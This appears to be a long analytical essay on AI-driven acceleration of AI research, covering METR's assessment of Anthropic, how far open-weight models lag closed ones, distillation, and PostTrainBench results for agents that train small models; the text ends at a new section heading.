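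People had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This count excludes failures, so the agents succeeded on their own in fewer than half of all attempts at tasks of that length. The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models may have improved at carrying out research tasks without improving much at the parts that researchers find hardest.

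Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the judges had no stake in either company's success, which is rare in this field.

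Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mainly assists them. Research there goes faster because people work with Claude, and only slightly because Claude contributes on its own. METR did see some signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

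### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of a frontier company's research so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

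METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency. It also interviewed about fifteen staff members. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR couldn't freely explore the internal systems or the unreleased models, and that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

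The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimates that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would mean Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

METR's overall judgement also takes the interviews and the confidential data into account. It thinks Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Simply subtracting 80% of the increase suggests that Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

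The estimate of 1.9x is sensitive to the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR gets 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

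Even 1.9x is far below the gains that Anthropic and its staff report for single tasks or people:

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of code in the repeated test | 52x | One task, with Mythos Preview |
| Self-reported productivity | 12x | Individual staff in October 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | 8x | Coding in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 |
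| Yearly rise in AECI | 1.9x | Progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with before |

The figures are in different units, but one would expect a drop like this if coding speeds up much more than the rest of the research.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how quickly real-world effects grow. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

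METR's researchers hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. They thought that, given diminishing returns, it would require a remarkable increase in something other than training compute. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Most of the METR staff on the project now accept about 2x, though they still disagree with one another. The result is more credible because they had expected otherwise, but outsiders can't see most of what changed their minds.

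Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what is driving the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap". If he is right, part of Anthropic's advantage is know-how that other developers could copy, and someone with only Claude's weights would lack it.

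Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the case based on hidden evidence is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

### Compute as the rival explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If that's right, the other sources of progress must have sped up more than the total did. Suppose bigger training runs used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and still supply the same amount. Everything else, such as better algorithms and data, would then have to advance 2.8 times as fast as before to bring total progress to 1.9 times its earlier rate.

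But Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, objects in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that AI companies use chips for more than training. Anthropic uses inference compute for coding, experiment design, analysis and producing artificial training data. Every frontier company has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

Ball also mentions David Holtz, a colleague at OpenAI, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics, and both gave their own views too. The sceptics complained that the redactions left METR's report insufficiently rigorous, or that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because its spending on compute is growing even faster. All three men work for Anthropic's competitors, but that doesn't settle whether they are right about compute, a question others have tried to answer with numbers.

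Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the fact that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI lets them test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour (both human and AI) to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45.

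Under this formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. To double the pace without more compute, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration after adjusting for growth in research compute. He says this conclusion doesn't depend on the particular formula. However, it assumes that Anthropic has expanded its research compute as its incentives suggest.

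METR's and Tadepalli's percentages may differ more than their views do. If Anthropic assigned more chips to research because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the acceleration from those chips too. But progress that came from extra chips doesn't count towards self-sustaining acceleration, so the smaller share is the one that matters for the automation threshold. It is also the better guide to what a model could do for people who download it and have no extra chips.

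Ball's other objection is that there is ample evidence of "weak recursion" at Anthropic and OpenAI but almost none of "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Ball suspects that it is very often people who specify the "well-specified tasks" on which Claude has improved so quickly.

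This seems a fair reading of the evidence, but the automation threshold doesn't require strong recursion. An assistant that makes people much more productive could meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% condition even if people still chose every research question. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could make capabilities rise faster over the next year than they ever have. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, but supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies.

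A single new training method could also speed up progress, whether or not AI helped to invent it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The study, published in April, predates the newest Anthropic models. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

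### When the pace changed

Anthropic's reports from the second half of 2026 help to date the change. In August, the company said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

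The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less sure the models were still below it, partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement.

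In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the card's estimate at 1.5x or more. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7x. METR's October estimate was higher, at about 2x, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. It doesn't contradict the earlier findings, especially given how wide METR's range is.

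A few days before METR published, Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. None of its current models had been identified as past the threshold, but the evaluation was still under way, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

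Anthropic wrote its S-1 for investors, so it has reasons to sound both confident and careful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, the core of the business plan. Progress towards that goal would appeal to investors. But Anthropic must also warn them about risks, and it can be sued for omitting a foreseeable one. The disclosure is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously than that the threshold is close.

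The date of the change is unclear from publicly released models alone. Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 AECI points above the trend of its earlier models, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above that trend, within the margin of error. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out reading these results as a single jump followed by a return to normal. The Indian Express reports that these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

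The acceleration shows up most clearly in the models that finished training in October, but they can't have caused much of it, because they did nothing to speed up the research behind their own design. Anthropic's researchers did that work over the preceding months with earlier models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had by April, and Mythos 5. AI therefore probably began to change the company's pace at a lower capability level than that of the October models.

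It is still unclear whether any of these models have passed the automation threshold. Anthropic kept adding chips during the year, so its acceleration may not have been self-sustaining, and METR's public report doesn't show how much research effort each gain in capability added. Noticeably speeding up a well-equipped company's research is a weaker requirement, and the best guess from this record is that it takes a model of roughly Mythos Preview's level. To offer comparable help, a public model would have to match what Anthropic had in April 2026, and its users would need enough chips and skilled staff to make use of it.

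## How far public models trail the frontier

In early December 2026, published estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's research changed so much over the year that these estimates lead to different conclusions about whether people can already download a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

### Measuring a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a given test score and an open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which passed several of o1-preview's scores, on 20 January 2025. The lag on those scores was 4.3 months.

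*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) uses this pair to explain that a lag can be assigned to either of two dates. If the 4.3-month lag is assigned to January 2025, it is backward-looking and measures the age of the closed models that open models had matched by then. If it is assigned to September 2024, it is forward-looking and measures how long open models would take to match the closed models of that date.

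The backward-looking and forward-looking lags differ whenever the lag is changing. Suppose open models matched January's closed models in May, but won't match May's closed models until the following January. In May, the backward-looking lag is four months and the forward-looking lag is eight, though nobody can know the second figure yet. The estimates below are all backward-looking, so they show how far behind the models people can download today are.

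A lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, because it matched the 64-day-old Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, released on 1 December, was 177 days behind.

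The measured lag behind the same closed model can vary widely with the choice of tests. Raschka used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparing models over time, and found that R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined other benchmarks and found that R1 fell short of o1-preview. By that measure, open models took eight and a half months to catch up, with DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025.

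### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI's estimate of four months covers January to late May 2026, before Kimi K3 came out. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

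A model that is probably worse can pass that test. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, which is higher than GPT-5's 150.0 from the previous August but lower than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.

The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises 14 points a year, so 8 points are about seven months of progress. Four months is therefore the shortest lag at which the data can't rule out that open models are as good as the earlier closed models. Six or seven months is a better estimate of the actual lag.

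Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. The index also includes only models with enough public scores, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

### Tests that developers know

Ihle and colleagues directly compared how far open models trail closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model and an open model first crossed each one. From about 110 such pairs of dates, they concluded that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

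The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train towards the tests they know, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. Cloutier and colleagues say a developer can easily raise a public score by building practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

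Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern in Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reproduced. It was 3 to 9 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the full Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and 16 to 26 points behind them on a set of questions labelled HLE-Diamond. Training towards the better-known exam could explain the wider gap on HLE-Diamond, but so could harder questions.

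Rankings can also change quickly when the tests change. In October, K3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, VentureBeat). Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and by late November K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of this gap comes from new closed models, but the article also reports that Chinese models lost ground on the added benchmarks, including one for how often a model makes things up.

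Epoch AI tests models on IKEA furniture assembly by having them reason about 60 photos of three builds. Few developers are likely to have trained for this test. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier on it in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Why the private lag may be too long

The testing itself could account for some of the eight-to-ten-month lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret don't send them to a Chinese developer's own servers. Ihle and colleagues, who run one of the private benchmarks, instead use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, as do METR and Epoch AI. These hosts sometimes run a model with bugs that slightly weaken it. Testers can catch such bugs by comparing several hosts, but subtle ones are hard to rule out.

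Two of the private sources may also favour closed models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Anyone who tests a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles sends them through the company's servers. If either exposure raised closed models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds too early, which makes the lag look longer than it is. Closed models may also get more test runs, and so more chances to cross a threshold first by luck.

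The underlying data are limited because hardly any benchmark has tested every important open and closed model in the same way. Ihle and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which pairs were fair comparisons, and overruled it where they thought it was too strict. On Humanity's Last Exam, all the open models' first crossings rely on scores that didn't come from the exam's official leaderboard.

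METR's time horizons would be especially useful here, but they barely cover open models. A reader of the study commented that METR last evaluated a Chinese model in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2. According to the comment, Kimi K2 had a horizon of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then almost nine months old. That agrees with the private lag, but it is a single second-hand result, obtained with an older version of METR's method and before Kimi K3 was released.

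Ihle and colleagues suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests. Closed companies have more varied data and more business customers whose complaints they can learn from, and even private benchmarks consist of the kind of checkable tasks that developers train on. They call this speculation, but it seems plausible for AI research, where much of the work is hard to check. The lag on private tests is therefore probably a better guide than the lag on public ones, despite its faults.

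### Cyberattacks and long tasks

Governments have tested open models most carefully on cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier.

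The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

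AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, the same weakness would hurt it in AI research. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

The best closed models then jumped ahead. AISI counts the gains in cyber skills from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it has seen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch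 AI estimated, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by six to seven months.

These results may exaggerate how far some public models trail in general. Moonshot deliberately left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, so low scores on attacks are weak evidence of how well it can write experiment code.

### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a closed company pulls ahead with an advance that others then learn to copy. The researchers find that the time open models need to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

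This trend covers only three eras and relies mostly on the public benchmarks that open developers find easiest to train for. Ihle and colleagues find that the gap has instead grown on both public and private tests since January 2025, when R1 brought it to its smallest. Epoch AI's average has also risen slightly, from three months for 2023 through October 2025 to four months for early 2026. AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and then saw it narrow, but that was before any open model had to match the jump of April 2026.

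Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how much trends in the gap between open models and the frontier depend on the choice of test. He fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind on Raschka's index.

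There is no good evidence that the gap is steadily growing or shrinking. The record better fits a gap that widens with each closed advance and narrows as others copy it. If so, an estimate made just after a big open release will look too optimistic a few months later.

### Distillation

One way to copy an advance is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the stronger model's reasoning is visible, the developer can train on that too. The weaker model then learns from worked solutions to problems that it might have needed many attempts to solve.

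Distillation has probably become more useful as AI developers have shifted compute towards post-training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised examples and practice tasks, and a stronger model's answers are a cheap substitute for them. Qian writes that China's industry for producing these examples and tasks is still young.

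Nobody has published a good measurement of how much public models depend on distillation to catch up with the frontier. Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit distillation for much of the Chinese companies' progress, while several of the companies deny it. Cloutier and colleagues say that distillation helps secrets spread, but they don't estimate how much.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at cyberattacks. This is the outlet's hypothesis, not a finding of the institutes that tested the model. It could be right if closed models refuse to write attacks, because a developer distilling them would then have few good answers to copy. But a model trained without distillation could have the same weakness if its training data included little about attacks.

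Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is reportedly a problem for DeepSeek. Mozilla found in September that Chinese models lagged by three to six months. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. The United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of such chips. If the lag does grow in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the obstacles to distillation or the chip restrictions were responsible.

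K3.1 Pro's short lag doesn't show that the defences failed. Moonshot announced the model in the same month that Anthropic described the defences, so most of the training must have happened earlier. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so they can't use it to copy a model that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps for its own research.

### Matching the dates

Given the lag in months, we can look up what closed models were doing for AI research when they were at the level public models have now reached. A four-month lag would put public models in early December 2026 at the level closed models had reached in early August. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, by the company's own rating. A lag of eight to ten months would put public models at the level of February to early April, when Claude's share was near the start of its rise from under 1% in February.

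Mythos Preview was probably the first model to make a noticeable difference to Anthropic's pace. Cloutier and colleagues treat Claude Fable 5 as its public release, and Fable 5 came out 177 days before 3 December. If open models lag by less than about six months, people can already download a model of roughly that level. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro has passed Fable 5 and Amazon's Ergo has matched it. By Epoch AI's stricter count, open models would be right at the six-month boundary, and by the private benchmarks they would still be a few months short of Fable 5's level.

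Both comparisons assume that the lag hasn't changed since the estimates were made, mostly in spring and summer. They also assume that a public model with the same benchmark score as a closed one is equally useful in research.

The match with Claude's share of the work also relies on the false assumption that Anthropic's researchers can't use a closed model before it goes on sale. Lag estimates count only from the sale date. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable. For GPT-4, the gap was 218 days.

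If Anthropic did its August research with models about four months from release, a public model four months behind the released frontier is about eight months behind Anthropic's internal one. It would match what Anthropic had in April, when Mythos Preview was new. A lag of eight to ten months would become twelve to fourteen, which would match public models to late 2025, before the rise began. Adding four months may be too much, because release delays vary a lot and Anthropic's staff also use models that are already on sale. But any such correction moves the match earlier, so 26% is best read as an upper limit on what public models could lead today.

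### Half the uplift

The gap in ECI points gives a second estimate, which doesn't depend on release dates. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each point adds 9% to what AI contributes to research. Over 8 points, that compounds to a factor of almost exactly 2 (1.09^8). A public model 8 points behind would therefore provide half the uplift of the frontier model. If the frontier model makes researchers four times as productive, the public one makes them twice as productive.

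The result depends on the size of the gap and the gain per point. The table includes a 12-point gap, which is about how far the frontier advances in ten months, and a 15% gain, the level a self-sustaining acceleration would require.

| Gain per ECI point | Share of frontier uplift left at 8 points behind | At 12 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 56% |
| 9% | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 33% | 19% |

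The 9% depends on the engineers' claimed 4x uplift, which is probably too high. If the true uplift over the same 16 points was 2x, each point added about 4.4%, and a model 8 points behind would still provide a 1.4x uplift. If the true uplift at the frontier is smaller, then public models help less in absolute terms, but their uplift is closer to the frontier's.

The sum also assumes that every point adds the same percentage, which matters more. If the gain per point rises with capability, as an automation threshold would require, most of the uplift comes from the last few points, which public models lack. In the earlier example, with 1% for each of the first 8 points and 18% for each of the last 8, a model 8 points behind would provide an uplift of only 1.08x, which few researchers would notice, compared with 4x at the frontier.

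Finally, the calculation treats 8 points on general benchmarks as 8 points of research ability. It also changes only the model, so it estimates what Anthropic's researchers would lose if they replaced Claude with a public model but kept their chips, data and colleagues.

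## What public models have done in AI research

Giving public and closed models the same research task is a more direct way to compare them at AI research than general benchmarks, which can't show whether a model 8 points behind the frontier is equally far behind at research. In the best test of this kind, an agent trains a small language model without help. Public models perform close to most closed models released in the same months, but well behind the best closed model.

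Results of this kind always involve two models, one that does the research and one that it improves. In many published results, a closed model does the research and trains an open one. The feedback loop depends on how well a public model does the research.

### Ten hours to train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark, one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. A base model has learned from a large body of text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The agent gets no starter code and has to find training data, write the code, run it and hand in a better model. There are 28 runs, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice. Each run uses up to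 about $30 of chip time.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, trained Google's open model Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. Before training, Gemma solved none of the test problems. Claude's first attempt, using 203,000 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7% of the problems. A further attempt with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3% shortly before the deadline. The fees for using Claude came to $4.62.

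The overall score is a weighted average of the finished models' benchmark scores. Untrained base models average 7.5%. The instruction-following versions that the base models' developers released average 51.1%, which is the human reference. The developers used far more computing time, but they wanted one model that was good at many things, while an agent can train a separate specialized model for each benchmark. An agent that beat 51.1% would therefore still not have done everything the developers did.

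In March 2026, the best closed model acting as a researcher was Claude Opus 4.6, with 23.2%, and the best open one was Z.ai's GLM-5, with 13.9%. Two older open models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, produced no overall improvement. The table compares these leaders with later models in ordinary agent software. The later scores come from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), *TrainExplorer* (2026), and *Import AI 468*, from the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

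| Model doing the research | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 33.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Closed | 23.2% |
| GLM-5 (March) | Open | 13.9% |

Kimi K3 scored within about two points of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. That difference is too small to mean much, because the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points when Rank and colleagues repeated the test with Opus 4.6. K3 also lost a lot of points on one benchmark, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. The models K3 trained averaged 9.7% on it, compared with 94.4% for those GPT-5.6 Sol trained. If K3 had matched Sol on that benchmark, its overall score would have been about 38%, higher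 than Sol's. Fable 5 is clearly ahead of both.

GLM-5.2 does better on PostTrainBench than its general ability would suggest. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and scored only 21.4% on the test in March. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that GLM-5.2 led all models on the test when it came out in June. Z.ai designed it for coding and long agent jobs, so it may really be better at this work. But the tasks and the logs of other agents' attempts were already public, so developers could also have trained towards the test.

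The first 20 points or so on PostTrainBench are the easiest. Rank and colleagues expected in March that agents would get from 7.5% to around 30% relatively easily, because base models often know an answer but write it in the wrong form. Showing a base model a few worked examples, without any training, raises the average to 18.1%. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that scored zero on its first attempt to train Gemma 3 4B for a science exam, then raised the score by looking at the answers and repairing their format.

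Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have roughly reached the end of this easy stretch. Rank and colleagues thought that reaching 50% or more would probably require reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success), distillation from a stronger model, or new methods. In their tests, every agent relied mainly on the most familiar method, training the model to imitate good examples. PostTrainBench has so far measured how competently a model applies known techniques, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can invent new ones.

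### Shorter and longer versions

OpenAI introduced PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version of PostTrainBench, which consists of twelve five-hour runs. A score of 0 means the agent didn't improve on the base model, and 100 means it matched the developers' own version. Gao and colleagues tested several models on it using the same agent software. DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 62.9, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 53.0.

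The comparison favours the open models. Gao and colleagues let them reason at maximum effort but set GPT-5.5 to medium, and OpenAI already had a better model than GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model also used distillation from a larger model in 10 of its 28 runs on the full test, while GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow distillation, but it works only while there is a stronger model to copy.

Open and closed models both do much better with far more compute. The startup Intology, which makes the agent program Locus, built a version of the test that uses more than 4,000 hours of H100 time. Clark reports scores of 44.3% for Opus 4.8 and 42.7% for GLM-5.2. Locus reached 51.6% and beat Alibaba's official release of Qwen3-1.7B across the set of benchmarks. At the $2.50–3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed, 4,000 hours cost $10,000–12,000, so a small research group could afford to reproduce the open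 model's result.

Clark, whose company sells the models that score highest on the normal ten-hour test, guessed that agents would pass the test's 51.1% reference score before the end of 2026.

### Better software around the same model

People can make a downloaded model better at research by improving the software that turns it into an agent, without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own software but only 7.7% in OpenCode, a general open-source program. Rank and colleagues also used OpenCode for GLM-5 and most other open models, so part of the gap they found in March may have come from the software.

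AI agents tend to pick a familiar training method and then only adjust its details. They also often change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer, a program from researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, addresses both problems. Its planning agent lists methods worth trying from a library of more than 300 research papers. Three other agents then work in a repeating cycle, in which one proposes a change to a single part of the training process, another carries it out, and the third compares the result with the version before the change.

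With TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2's score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, a gain larger than the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Limiting agents to one change at a time and including a planning step both contributed. On the smallest base model, the score was 37.8% with the full program, 34.2% when agents could change several things at once, and 32.5% without the planning step.

An older model, GLM-4.7, gained even more. It achieved nothing in OpenCode in March but scored 33.4% with ANDES, a tool that helps agents produce training data. The figures come from different teams, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a model's score in plain software can evidently understate what users could achieve with it.

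The 39.0% score is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2%, but Sol had only OpenAI's standard software. Special software also helps closed models. Locus raised Claude Opus 5 from 34.1% to 44.7%, and Clark says the organisers of PostTrainBench checked that result. Better software can bring a public model to where the frontier was some months ago, but it doesn't close the gap if people with closed models use it too.

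Much of the gain also comes from what people already know. AutoTrainess, a program that raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%, builds human training expertise into the steps it offers the agent. TrainExplorer's library consists of published research. This knowledge helps an agent because a lot of AI engineering is the careful use of known methods. But once an agent has caught up with the literature, it has to discover something new to improve further.

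### Teaching a model to do research

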